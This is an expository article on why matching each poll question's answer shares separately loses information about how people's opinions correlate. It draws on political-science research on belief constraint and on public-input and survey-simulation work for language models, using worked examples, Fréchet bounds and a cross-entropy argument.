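# Correlated public opinions and the problem of matching each question's split separately

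## Background: from public votes to a model's answers

Opinions are correlated when knowing a person's answer to one question helps predict their answer to another. For example, someone who wants fewer cars in the city centre will probably also want more cycle lanes. Polls and public votes usually report only the share of people who chose each answer to each question, not which answers came from the same person.

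The omission now matters for artificial intelligence because developers ask the public how their language models (AI systems that produce text) should behave, and researchers use such models to imitate the answers of whole populations. A model can reproduce the vote on every question and still produce combinations of views that almost nobody holds.

### Collecting the public's views

Some developers collect votes on short statements. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults which rules an AI chatbot should follow. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements and add their own. Participants wrote 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes.

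The researchers then picked statements by a score meant to protect minorities. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups, each made up of people who voted similarly. A statement's score was the estimated probability of agreement in one group multiplied by the probability in the other. The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other would have just missed it, with a score of 0.72. The selected statements became the written principles on which the researchers trained a model. The links between people's votes therefore shaped the groups, but each statement was judged on its own score, regardless of what else its supporters had backed.

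OpenAI instead asked people to judge finished replies. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts on contested matters and ranked four possible replies to each. Researchers and an AI model then drafted changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, where the rankings departed from it. OpenAI lists as a limitation that participants judged behaviours in isolation, without weighing trade-offs between principles.

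Conventional surveys cover more people or more countries. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans. Of these, 64% worried about job losses from AI, 71% wanted the government involved in its development and regulation, and 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens to select every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious" while 47% chose "concerned". Those percentages could be the same whether everyone who chose "concerned" also chose "cautious" or almost nobody chose both.

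There are good reasons to report results one question at a time. A legislator deciding on a bill, or a company deciding on a rule, wants to know how many people support it. The number of possible answer combinations also quickly becomes too large to print. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow 1,048,576 sets of answers, far more than any of these surveys had respondents. And in many exercises, nobody answers every question. The Polis participants cast fewer than 40 votes each on average. If the platform had assigned the 275 statements evenly at random, fewer than twenty people would have voted on both statements in a typical pair.

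Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* that most studies of language models also generate a model's answers one question at a time and compare them with the human figures for that question.

Anthropic's survey contains one exception, which gives an idea of what reporting each question separately leaves out. The company asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow, and compared the replies with their worries about becoming mentally dependent on it. Roughly a fifth of the 56% who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with roughly a third of the 44% who did not worry. The separate totals (56% worried, about a quarter expecting disruption) would have fitted the opposite pattern just as well, which is probably what most readers would have guessed.

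### Three ways to respond to disagreement

Developers who know how a population divides must still decide what a model should do about it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) set out three possibilities in *Position*, a roadmap to "pluralistic alignment", which means designing AI systems for people with differing values.

An Overton response presents the whole range of reasonable views. It is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A steerable response is consistent with an attribute supplied with the prompt, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value. A distributional response varies when the question is repeated, and each answer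 appears as often as it does in the population.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose that 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change. An Overton response describes all three positions. A steerable response might prioritize access for people with limited mobility and answer accordingly. A distributional model recommends a broad expansion in 50% of its replies, an expansion with exemptions in 30%, and no change in 20%.

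These aims can conflict. A view that 2% of people hold may deserve a place in an overview of the debate, but a model that answers in proportion will rarely express it. Each aim also has a weakness. An overview can give false balance to a poorly supported view, and steering a model by a broad label can produce a stereotype. Proportional answers require someone to choose the population first, which is awkward for a general-purpose chatbot with users everywhere.

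The distributional condition matters most here, because it is the one that refers to vote shares. Sorensen and colleagues give it in words, for a given prompt. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for a possible answer, *M* for the model and *G* for the population. Then

$$P_M(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every answer } y,$$

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and the right side is the share of the population that would give it.

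The condition had the same shape in October 2026, when Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works in and around the field. Their version is

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where *H* stands for the human respondents and *g* for the group or country in question. They add that surveys can only estimate the human side, so the target is itself uncertain.

In both versions *x* is a single question, and neither constrains how a model's answers to different questions relate. The same formula would cover combinations of answers if *x* were a whole questionnaire and *y* a complete set of answers, but researchers generally treat each survey question as a separate prompt. That amounts to separate matching, which means making a model's answers fit the figures for each question without regard to how answers to different questions go together.

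### Splits, profiles and the joint distribution

Correct totals can hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, where option A has 80% support in one and 20% in the other. A model that swaps these figures is badly wrong about both groups but still gets the overall 50-50 result right. Similarly, a model can match the split on each question and still be wrong about how answers to different questions are correlated.

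Imagine a town of 100 residents and two yes-or-no questions: should the town expand its car-free streets, and should it charge more for parking?

| | Charge more for parking: yes | Charge more for parking: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expand car-free streets: yes** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Expand car-free streets: no** | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The *split* on a question is the share of the population choosing each answer. Here both splits are 50-50, and they appear in the row and column of totals. Statisticians call a split a marginal distribution. Quirk's *Marketing Research and Insight Glossary* likewise defines "marginal" as the distribution of answers to one question without considering other variables.

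A *profile* is one person's answers to all the questions in the set. Two yes-or-no questions allow four profiles, one for each inner cell of the table. The *joint distribution* is the share of the population holding each profile: 45% yes-yes, 45% no-no, 5% yes-no and 5% no-yes. Adding these shares along the rows and columns gives each question's split, but the splits don't determine the joint distribution, because many different sets of inner cells add up to the same totals. Filling in those cells requires *linked answers*, data that record which answers came from the same person. If the town had asked one sample of residents the first question and another sample the second, it would have learned only the totals.

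*Correlation* condenses the link into a number between −1 and 1. For two yes-or-no questions with "yes" shares *p* and *q*, it is

$$r = \frac{P(\text{yes, yes})\,P(\text{no, no}) - P(\text{yes, no})\,P(\text{no, yes})}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}.$$

For the town, the value is (0.45 × 0.45 − 0.05 × 0.05) / 0.25 = 0.8. Zero would mean that neither answer helps to predict the other. A negative value would mean that support for one policy tends to go with opposition to the other. Political scientists use the word *constraint* for the degree to which one answer predicts others. Constraint is high in this town, because a person who guesses a resident's view on parking from their view on streets will be right 90 times out of 100, compared with 50 by tossing a coin.

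A model can match both splits perfectly while drawing each answer independently, like two tosses of a fair coin. Each of the four profiles then comes up a quarter of the time. The two mixed profiles, yes-no and no-yes, make up half of the model's output, although only 10 residents in 100 hold one. The correlation between the two answers is zero, compared with 0.8 among residents. The model still satisfies the distributional condition exactly on each prompt.

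*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) describes an everyday example of this problem. People who report high satisfaction with life often also report being happy. A simulator that predicts the two answers separately can get the number of satisfied people and the number of happy people right without making them largely the same people. A researcher who then sorted the simulated respondents into types, or based a decision on several answers at once, could make mistakes even though every percentage was correct.

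### Three meanings of "incoherent"

Calling a mixed profile incoherent can mean that its answers contradict each other, that almost nobody holds it, or that no common reason supports it. A profile can fail one of these standards and still meet the others.

Participants in OpenAI's public-input study ranked replies, and also rated and wrote criteria for what a good reply should do. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the results in *CoVal*. One participant asked the model to "be neutral and take a position on one side". No reply could do both, and the researchers filtered out contradictory entries like this one.

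Criteria that make sense individually can also conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants on average favoured leaving out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, but also favoured including relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues kept such conflicts in the full dataset and made a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. The shorter version often leans towards the dominant views among participants, as they acknowledge, so removing contradictions can also remove minority views.

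In the imaginary town, only five people want more car-free streets and oppose more expensive parking, but this rare combination is not contradictory. One of these residents may want a quiet street outside the school and also have a disabled father who visits by car, and so would have a good reason for each answer. Rarity also depends on the population, since the same profile could be the most common one in the next town. A model that produced this profile in one reply out of twenty would represent this town accurately, but the coin-tossing model produces it in one out of four. Nobody could detect that error from a single conversation, because each profile the model produces matches the views of at least one resident.

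The remaining meaning concerns reasons. Williams and colleagues give the example of people who highly value both family and respect for authority, where a traditionalist worldview may underlie both answers. Some profiles have no such shared reason. For example, a person may want a chatbot to refuse medical questions because it might be wrong, but to answer legal questions freely even though it might be wrong there too. These answers are logically compatible, and many people may give them. But the stated reason for the first answer counts against the second, and no common reason supports both unless the person can point to some difference between medicine and law.

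A popular profile can therefore lack a common reason, and it can even be contradictory. For example, many users might like a reply that takes no side and also tells them who is right. Counting cannot reveal these defects. Wu and Bodhwani point out that matching the frequency of people's answers to a single question does not show that a model has recovered their reasons. The same is true of matching the joint distribution.

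A model's representation of people's disagreement can be held to several standards of faithfulness. Matching the split on each question is the least demanding and the easiest to check. Matching the full joint distribution, so that every profile is as common in the model's answers as in the population, is far more demanding. There are two compromises between these standards. A developer can give the model personas, which are descriptions of people for it to answer as, and require only that each persona's answers be consistent with one another. Or the developer can model a few opinion groups and ignore the finer differences within them.

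## How strongly public opinions are linked

The imaginary town's correlation of 0.8 is much higher than is typical for real political opinions. *Partisans without Constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman, 2008) found an average correlation of only 0.15 between pairs of issues in US election surveys from 1972 to 2004. Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about how to interpret such low correlations. Some conclude that most people form their opinions one issue at a time, while others think that poor survey questions hide real links.

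### Converse's account of constraint

The political scientist Philip Converse started the debate with *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964). In his example of constraint from US politics, someone who opposed expanding Social Security, the public pension scheme, would probably also oppose federal aid to education and sharply progressive income taxes. He argued that such predictions work well for politicians and others who follow politics closely, but poorly for most citizens.

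On Converse's account, logic ties few opinions together. Nobody can consistently want more public spending, lower taxes and a healthier budget, yet Americans who favoured more welfare services also tended to be keener on cutting taxes. Most combinations that look natural arise socially, when a few people work out a package of positions and others learn from them "what goes with what". These packages can surprise outsiders. The Shakers, a religious sect that withdrew from the secular world much as the Amish do, prized labour-saving technology and built a prototype washing machine. People who pay little attention to politics rarely learn these packages, so Converse expected their opinions to be loosely linked.

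The evidence came partly from interviews in 1956, in which a national sample of Americans evaluated the parties and candidates in their own words. Converse sorted them by the kind of reasoning they used:

| Level | Basis for judging parties and candidates | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ideologues | Active use of an abstract yardstick, nearly always liberal against conservative | 2.5% |
| Near-ideologues | Passing or uncertain use of such a yardstick | 9% |
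| Group interest | Benefits or harm to groups such as farmers or workers | 42% |
| Nature of the times | War, peace or prosperity under a party, or a single policy | 24% |
| No issue content | Party loyalty without policy, or a candidate's personal qualities | 22.5% |

One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for working people against the rich, but he also felt strongly that private business should run electric power and housing. When interviewers returned to the sample in 1960, 37% could not say what "liberal" and "conservative" meant, and only 17% explained the difference in broad terms.

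People may have well-organized opinions without being able to describe how they are organized, so Converse compared actual answers. Candidates for Congress in 1958 and a national sample of the public answered similar questions about jobs, schools, housing, racial discrimination and foreign policy. The averages below use a coefficient that, like a correlation, runs from −1 to 1.

| Pair of answers | Candidates | Public |
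|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| One domestic and one foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Candidates' opinions on a domestic and a foreign issue were thus slightly more closely linked than the public's opinions on two domestic issues. Some of the public's opinions were also linked in the opposite direction from the candidates'. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education tended to want an active role for the United States abroad. Expecting the same of the public would have led to less accurate predictions than expecting no link.

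The one large exception was the public's answers about school desegregation and about fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, which had a coefficient of 0.57, far above any other pair. The candidates' coefficient for a similar pair was 0.31, although their question about schools also mentioned federal aid, which confused some of them. Converse attributed the public's high coefficient to many people answering both questions according to how they felt about Black Americans. Citizens with little interest in ideology can therefore have closely linked opinions when the questions concern a group they recognize.

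### How much of the looseness is measurement error

People misread vague questions, and they pick almost at random when no option fits their view. Errors of this kind pull correlations towards zero. If the errors on two questions are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y},$$

where *ρ* is the reliability of each question, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects lasting differences between people. Suppose that two underlying opinions have a correlation of 0.5 and each question has a reliability of 0.4. The survey will then show a correlation of 0.2.

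Averaging several questions on the same subject lets the errors cancel. The average of *k* equally good questions has a reliability of

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Ten questions that each have a reliability of 0.4 give an average with a reliability of 0.87. Two such averages would have a correlation of 0.43, close to the true correlation of 0.5.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) used this method on US surveys and concluded that stable policy opinions are widespread, at least within broad areas of policy. Hare (2021), in *Constrained Citizens?*, observes that more sophisticated measurement has generally led researchers to conclude that the public's opinions are more organized. Baldassarri and Gelman also found closer links between areas of policy when they averaged questions.

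Measurement error probably doesn't explain all of Converse's results, though. If opinions were equally linked in both populations and only the public's answers were noisier, those answers would need to be about 43% as reliable as the candidates' to lower the coefficient between domestic issues from 0.53 to 0.23. The coefficient between an issue and party preference would then fall from 0.39 to about 0.26, because it involves only one noisy issue answer, but the public's was 0.11. This calculation is rough because it treats Converse's coefficient as an ordinary correlation and assumes that both populations reported their party preference equally reliably. Random error also tends to weaken a link without reversing it, so it cannot easily explain the public's reversed pattern on education and foreign policy.

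Averaging shows whether people on the economic left tend to be on the left about moral questions, but it discards the particular answers that make up a profile. A person who wants more spending on schools and less on food stamps may get the same economic score as someone who wants the reverse.

A person can also hold a real opinion that none of their other opinions would predict. Lauderdale and colleagues divide the variation in people's answers into three parts: an ideological part, which people's views on other issues predict; an idiosyncratic part, which those views don't predict but which stays the same when people answer again; and instability. Idiosyncrasy and instability both lower the correlation between issues, but researchers can tell them apart by interviewing the same people more than once.

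Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, examined repeated interviews as a benchmark for language models and found that the models link unrelated opinions too tightly. In one of their surveys, 622 people answered 14 questions about subjects such as climate, taxes and veterans' care, and most answered them again ten days later. People with weaker party ties were no less consistent over time than strong partisans, which suggests that many who ignore the party line have lasting views of their own.

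### Parties sort their supporters

Baldassarri and Gelman asked whether Americans' opinions had become more closely linked to one another, or only to their party. Few survey questions appear in the same form every year, so they treated each correlation in each year as a data point and fitted a line

$$r_{pt} = a_p + b_p t + e_{pt}$$

for every pair of issues *p*, where *t* is time in decades, counted from a year in the 1980s, *a* is the pair's level in that year, *b* is its trend and *e* is the remaining error. The model pools information across pairs, which steadies the estimates for questions that interviewers asked only a few times. They fitted similar lines for each issue's correlation with party identification and with people's description of themselves as liberal or conservative.

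| Link | Average correlation | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Between two issues | 0.15 | +0.02 |
| Between an issue and party identification | 0.17 | +0.05 |
| Between an issue and liberal–conservative self-description | 0.22 | +0.04 |

Opinions had become more closely linked to party labels but were still only loosely linked to one another. About two thirds of the issue pairs had correlations between 0.04 and 0.26. Pairs within one area, such as two economic issues, averaged 0.23, and pairs from different areas averaged 0.12. If two yes-or-no questions each split a population in half and have a correlation of 0.15, someone who guesses one answer from the other will be right 57.5% of the time, compared with 90% in the imaginary town.

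Opinions were only loosely linked among Republicans in the 2004 survey. Republicans made up 40% of respondents, but only 23% of respondents were Republicans who called themselves conservative. Only 6% were conservative Republicans who also opposed abortion, at least in part, and took the conservative side on both affirmative action and health policy. Any long list of conditions will exclude most people, but the published shares for each issue imply that about 5% of respondents would have met every condition even if the three stances had been unrelated among conservative Republicans. Knowing that a conservative Republican opposed abortion therefore added little to what one could predict about their view of health insurance.

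The richest third of Americans became more consistent in their opinions on civil rights and moral issues, while the poorest third changed much less. People interested in politics had more closely linked opinions than others throughout the period, as Converse would have expected.

### Whether links have tightened since

Hare found more change by following 15 items in the same series of election studies from 1980 to 2016, with 24,059 respondents. The method gives each respondent *i* a position *θ* on a single left–right scale, and estimates how well that position predicts the answer to each item *j* in each year *t*:

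$$P(\text{answer} \le c) = \Phi(\alpha_{jct} - \beta_{jt}\theta_i).$$

Here *Φ* is the cumulative bell curve and *α* marks the boundary between one answer option and the next. The important quantity is *β*, which measures how closely the item is tied to the left–right scale. When *β* is zero, a person's position on the scale doesn't help predict their answer, and the further *β* is from zero, the closer the tie.

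None of the 15 items became less closely tied to ideology. The *β* for abortion was practically zero through the 1980s, but by 2016 abortion was about as ideological as defence spending. The *β* for health insurance rose sharply, mostly between 2008 and 2012, and the one for immigration rose between 2012 and 2016. On abortion, the environment and health insurance, the least politically sophisticated respondents in 2016 were about as constrained as the most sophisticated had been in the 1980s and 1990s. Nearly all the growth in constraint occurred among people who could correctly say which party was more conservative. That fits Converse's idea that people learn what goes with what from political elites, and it suggests that clearer party differences have helped more of the public learn this.

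Hare's result is partly compatible with Baldassarri and Gelman's. Baldassarri and Gelman's data ended in 2004, before some of the largest increases, and covered 47 issues, compared with Hare's 15 items. But one of those 15 is the respondent's own liberal–conservative label. The increase for that item shows people choosing labels that match their opinions better, which is not direct evidence of stronger links between issues. Hare's model also has only one dimension, so it cannot be used to tell whether people divide along a second one. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, the sociologist Austin Kozlowski described research with James Murphy that also found issue positions becoming more aligned.

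The evidence that links between opinions have tightened in the United States is therefore fairly strong, although the links were weak to begin with. Some pairs of opinions now have correlations far above the old average. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell asked 376 US adults to rate 64 statements. The 2,016 correlations between pairs of statements ranged from −0.65 to 0.76. People who wanted the government to prioritize climate change also tended to think that more guns were bad for society, with a correlation of 0.58. Ma and Powell recruited participants online, and their sample included 198 Democrats and only 85 Republicans, so these figures don't describe the nation as a whole.

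There is less evidence on such trends elsewhere, and links can also weaken. Hare cites research on Britain, where the main parties moved closer together from the 1990s and voters then became less sorted by party.

### What each measure can miss

To find *pairwise correlations*, researchers code each respondent's answers as numbers and calculate a correlation for each pair of questions. The method is simple, but opposite patterns can cancel out. If economic liberals tend to be socially liberal in one half of a population and socially conservative in the other half, the overall correlation can be zero. The Society Pages, a sociology site, describes work by Delia Baldassarri and Amir Goldberg on Americans who are liberal on one of these kinds of issue and conservative on the other.

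Figures for pairs of questions can also fail to show patterns across three or more answers. For example, a poll could have three yes-or-no questions to which everyone answers "yes" either twice or not at all, with the four possible sets of answers equally common. Every pair of questions would have a correlation of zero, yet any two answers would determine the third.

Asking the questions can itself create links between opinions. Converse describes an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered logically related statements through a long questionnaire for students. No one pointed out the connections, but when the students answered again a week later, they contradicted themselves less.

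*The first principal component* is the weighted sum of answers that varies most across the population. Researchers report its share of the total variation as a measure of how far opinions follow a single dimension. If *k* questions all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, the share is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}.$$

If every pair of 20 questions has a correlation of 0.15, the first principal component accounts for 19% of the variation, compared with 5% if the answers were unrelated. Weak links across many questions can therefore add up to a visible common dimension. But the share would also be 19% if four questions had correlations of 0.95 with one another and the other 16 were unrelated to anything, so the share alone is not enough to distinguish the two populations.

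*Latent class analysis* assumes that the population consists of a few hidden classes, and that answers are independent within each class. The share of people with a given profile is then

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_J)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{j=1}^{J}P(y_j\mid k),$$

where *π* is the size of each class, *K* the number of classes and *J* the number of questions. Software searches for the class sizes and answer probabilities that best fit the data. Two equal classes fit the imaginary town almost perfectly if members of one have a 95% chance of saying "yes" to each question and members of the other have a 5% chance. The method describes whole profiles, which correlations cannot do. However, it leaves out any links that remain inside a class, and the researcher has to decide how many classes to allow.

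*Belief networks* represent opinions as points joined by lines. In one version, a line shows the correlation that remains between two opinions after accounting for the others. If views on climate and guns have a correlation of 0.58, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with party identification, the remaining correlation is only 0.18, so party identification would account for most of the original correlation. A line doesn't mean that changing one opinion would change the other. In experiments by Coppock and Green (2022), even political elites, whose opinions are closely correlated, did not adjust related opinions when one opinion changed. Coppock and Green suggest that elites may be consistent partly because other people are more likely to rebuke them for inconsistency.

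*Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) uses the term differently, for a set of topics that share an underlying factor. It draws on a survey in which 564 Americans judged the truth of 64 controversial statements. Nine factors accounted for 72% of the variation in their answers. One covered 12 supernatural beliefs, such as ghosts and astrology, and another covered six partisan subjects, including gun control and unions. Belief in ghosts was almost unrelated to the partisan factor. However, the technique requires the factors to be uncorrelated, so it could not have shown whether, for example, religious beliefs as a whole are correlated with partisan beliefs as a whole.

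### Bundles of opinions and groups of people

Those factors show that certain topics form bundles, but they don't show whether people form separate groups. The same bundle could come from two camps or from a population spread evenly between two extremes.

The number of groups in a typology of public opinion seems to depend heavily on what the researcher wants to know, though published typologies can give the impression that people fall into separate camps. Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2021) looked for divisions inside each party's coalition and sorted Americans into nine groups by their political values and attitudes, based mainly on a survey of 10,221 adults. *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) sorted Americans surveyed between 1988 and 2024 into two groups to measure the distance between left and right. Both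 can be useful descriptions of the same country.

K-means clustering places a chosen number of centres among the respondents, assigns each person to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The procedure always returns the number of groups requested, even when no gap separates them. Cutting a single bell curve in the middle produces two equal groups whose averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart, although most people are near the boundary. Baldassarri and Gelman showed the same thing with four simulated opinions. As they raised the correlations between the opinions, the two clusters moved apart and each became tighter, even though the split on each issue stayed the same and no separate camps existed.

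Young and colleagues found that the two clusters in the United States have stayed the same size since 1988 and the range of opinion within each has not widened, but the distance between them has grown. That could reflect tighter links between opinions, more extreme opinions on individual issues, or both. Lee de-Wit, one of the researchers, told the University of Cambridge that the divisions are "still fuzzy" and that Americans do not form two entirely opposing tribes. The pattern doesn't carry over well to other countries, most of which have left and right clusters of unequal size.

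Disagreement within groups is another reason for caution. In the 2004 election survey, 85% of Republicans either did not call themselves conservative or took a non-conservative position on abortion, affirmative action or health policy. Almost 90% of Democrats either did not call themselves liberal or took a non-liberal position on at least one of these issues. Knowing a person's party therefore leaves much uncertain about their views, and a group's average profile may describe few of its members.

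Two hidden classes could produce the imaginary town's table, but so could a continuous left–right scale on which everyone has a slightly different position and answers "yes" above the midpoint, with a little individual variation on each question. To tell these accounts apart, researchers need to ask more questions and check whether there is a real shortage of people in the middle. The US evidence fits a broad left–right spread with many individual exceptions better than a small number of uniform camps.

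### Opinions about AI

There is little evidence about links between people's opinions on how AI should behave. Anthropic's survey provides one usable figure by comparing worry about dependency with the disruption people expected if AI became unavailable. The rounded shares imply a correlation of about −0.15, as weak as the average link between political issues in Baldassarri and Gelman's data. But this figure concerns people's own use of AI, not the rules a chatbot should follow.

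The votes behind Collective Constitutional AI do concern such rules, but few people voted on any given pair of statements. With 20 people, two unrelated statements will often show a correlation of 0.2 or more, positive or negative, by chance. About 170 people would have to vote on both statements before a correlation of 0.15 could be clearly distinguished from zero. Combining many pairs can still reveal a broad division, and the platform's software did find two groups of voters. But as with other clustering, finding two groups isn't enough to show that the public has two separate outlooks on AI.

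Converse's account suggests that most links between opinions on chatbot behaviour are weak where parties and commentators have not yet taught the public which positions belong together. Questions that involve a familiar group could be an exception, as questions about race were in the 1950s. For example, people might answer several questions about data, regulation and safety mainly according to how they feel about technology companies. To test this, researchers would need a few hundred people to answer the same full set of questions.

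## What is lost when each question is matched separately

Suppose a polling company asks a large sample of people the same ten yes-or-no questions and publishes the percentage who answered "yes" to each. Even if the percentages are accurate and a model trained on them reproduces them all, they leave out most of what the company learned about how respondents' answers to different questions were related.

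### Counting what the splits leave out

Ten yes-or-no questions allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different profiles. Their shares of the population add up to 100%, so any 1,023 of them determine the last. In general, *K* yes-or-no questions have *K* splits, but their joint distribution has 2ᴷ − 1 numbers that can vary freely. The company could also publish the correlation between every pair of questions, but that would add only *K*(*K* − 1)/2 numbers.

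| Questions | Splits | Pairwise correlations | Free numbers in the joint distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,575 |

The splits and the correlation are enough to fill in the whole table for two questions, but with three questions one number is still missing, even if every pairwise correlation is known. Iannucci, Faqeeh and colleagues (2024), in *Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes*, construct two populations of ten people that match on every pair of issues but differ when all three are considered together.

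Two populations can match on every question and every pair of questions but still differ in how many people hold each combination of opinions. For example, consider two populations of ten people and three policies. In population A, two people support all three policies, two oppose all three, and two people hold each of the three profiles with exactly two "yes" answers. In population B, four people support all three policies, and two people hold each of the three profiles with exactly one "yes" answer. In both populations, six people support any given policy and four support both policies in any given pair, but only population A includes people who oppose all three.

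### The range of possible overlaps

Two splits do limit how many people can hold both views. Write *p* for the share who say "yes" to one question, *q* for the share who say "yes" to the other, and *s* for the share who say "yes" to both. The overlap *s* can't be larger than *p* or *q*. The share who say "yes" to at least one question is *p* + *q* − *s*, because adding *p* and *q* counts the overlap twice. That share can't exceed 1, so *s* must be at least *p* + *q* − 1. Therefore

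$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \;\le\; s \;\le\; \min(p,\,q).$$

Statisticians call these limits Fréchet bounds. Any overlap between them is compatible with the two splits.

Saari and Sieberg (2001), in *The Sum of the Parts Can Violate the Whole*, study which sets of voters could have produced a given set of results. For example, suppose that 80 legislators vote on two questions, and the winning sides get 50 and 45 votes. Anywhere from 15 to 45 legislators could support both outcomes.

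| Legislators who support | Largest overlap | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 45 | 15 |
| Only the outcome with 50 votes | 5 | 35 |
| Only the outcome with 45 votes | 0 | 30 |
| Neither outcome | 30 | 0 |

With the smallest overlap, 65 of the 80 legislators dislike one of the outcomes, so separate majority decisions can add up to an unpopular package.

The range of possible overlap is widest when opinion is evenly divided. If 50% of people support each of two policies, the share who support both can be anywhere from 0 to 50%. If 95% support one and 90% support the other, that share must be between 85% and 90%. Matching each question separately therefore does little harm when nearly everyone agrees, but it can do much more on divisive questions, where pluralistic alignment matters most.

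The range can also be wide in real surveys. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, used archived US surveys that recorded several answers from each person. In a September 2019 survey, the splits alone were consistent with anywhere from 0% to 40.6% of respondents having both credit-card debt and a car loan. The linked answers showed that 28.0% had both.

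An analyst might try to narrow the range with a third question, such as whether people have investments. Wu and Xiao calculated the estimate an analyst would get by using how common each debt was among people with and without investments, and assuming that the two debts were unrelated within each group. The result was 21.2%, which is within the permitted range but about a quarter below the actual share of people with both debts.

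### Ten questions and two opposed groups

Small errors on pairs of questions can become large errors on whole profiles. A bigger town might have two equally large groups of residents who take opposite sides on ten policies. On each question, a resident has a 90% chance of following their own group, regardless of how they answered the others. Each question splits the town 50-50, because 90% of one group and 10% of the other say "yes".

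A resident sides with their own group on all ten questions with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If a model instead draws each answer separately from the 50-50 splits, all ten answers are on the same side as rarely as ten coin tosses come up alike, with probability 2/1,024, or about 0.2%.

Profiles with five answers on each side are at the other extreme. The questions can be divided this way in 252 ways, so the share of residents with such a profile is 252 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, or about 0.15%, compared with 252/1,024, or 24.6%, of independent draws.

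| Answers on each side | Residents | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 34.9% | 0.2% |
| 9 and 1 | 38.7% | 2.0% |
| 8 and 2 | 19.4% | 8.8% |
| 7 and 3 | 5.7% | 23.4% |
| 6 and 4 | 1.1% | 41.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 0.15% | 24.6% |

Nearly three quarters of the town's residents side with one group on at least nine of the ten questions, and only 1.3% split six-four or five-five. Almost two thirds of the independent draws split that evenly, so a reader of the simulated answers would wrongly conclude that most residents are moderates.

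The correlation of 0.64 between any two answers in this town is unrealistically strong. Baldassarri and Gelman found an average correlation of 0.15 in US surveys, which the town would match if residents followed their group only about 69% of the time. Then 2.6% of residents would have fully one-sided profiles and 10.9% would be split five-five. Independent draws would still produce one-sided profiles only one-thirteenth as often, and five-five profiles more than twice as often. The error is much smaller with realistic correlations, but it's still large enough to mislead someone who wants to know how many people are at the extremes.

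### Why training on splits doesn't correct the error

Developers train a model by adjusting it to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. To match splits, a common choice is the cross-entropy summed over questions:

$$L(Q) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{v} P_k(v)\,\log Q_k(v).$$

Here *Pₖ*(*v*) is the share of the population giving answer *v* to question *k*, and *Qₖ*(*v*) is the probability that the model gives it. The loss is lowest when the model's split on every question equals the population's. No term in the formula involves the answers to more than one question, so every joint distribution with the same splits has the same loss.

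The original two-question town shows how much this can conceal. The table compares three possible models, with losses in bits, where one bit is the information in one fair coin toss. The last column gives the cross-entropy for whole profiles instead of single answers.

| Model | Yes-yes | Yes-no | No-yes | No-no | Loss summed over questions | Loss on whole profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
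| Same links as residents | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 2 bits | 1.47 bits |
| Independent answers | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Opposite links | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% | 2 bits | 4.00 bits |

The last model gives 90% of its simulated residents a profile that only 10% of real residents hold. Its summed loss is already at its minimum, so longer training can't fix the mismatch.

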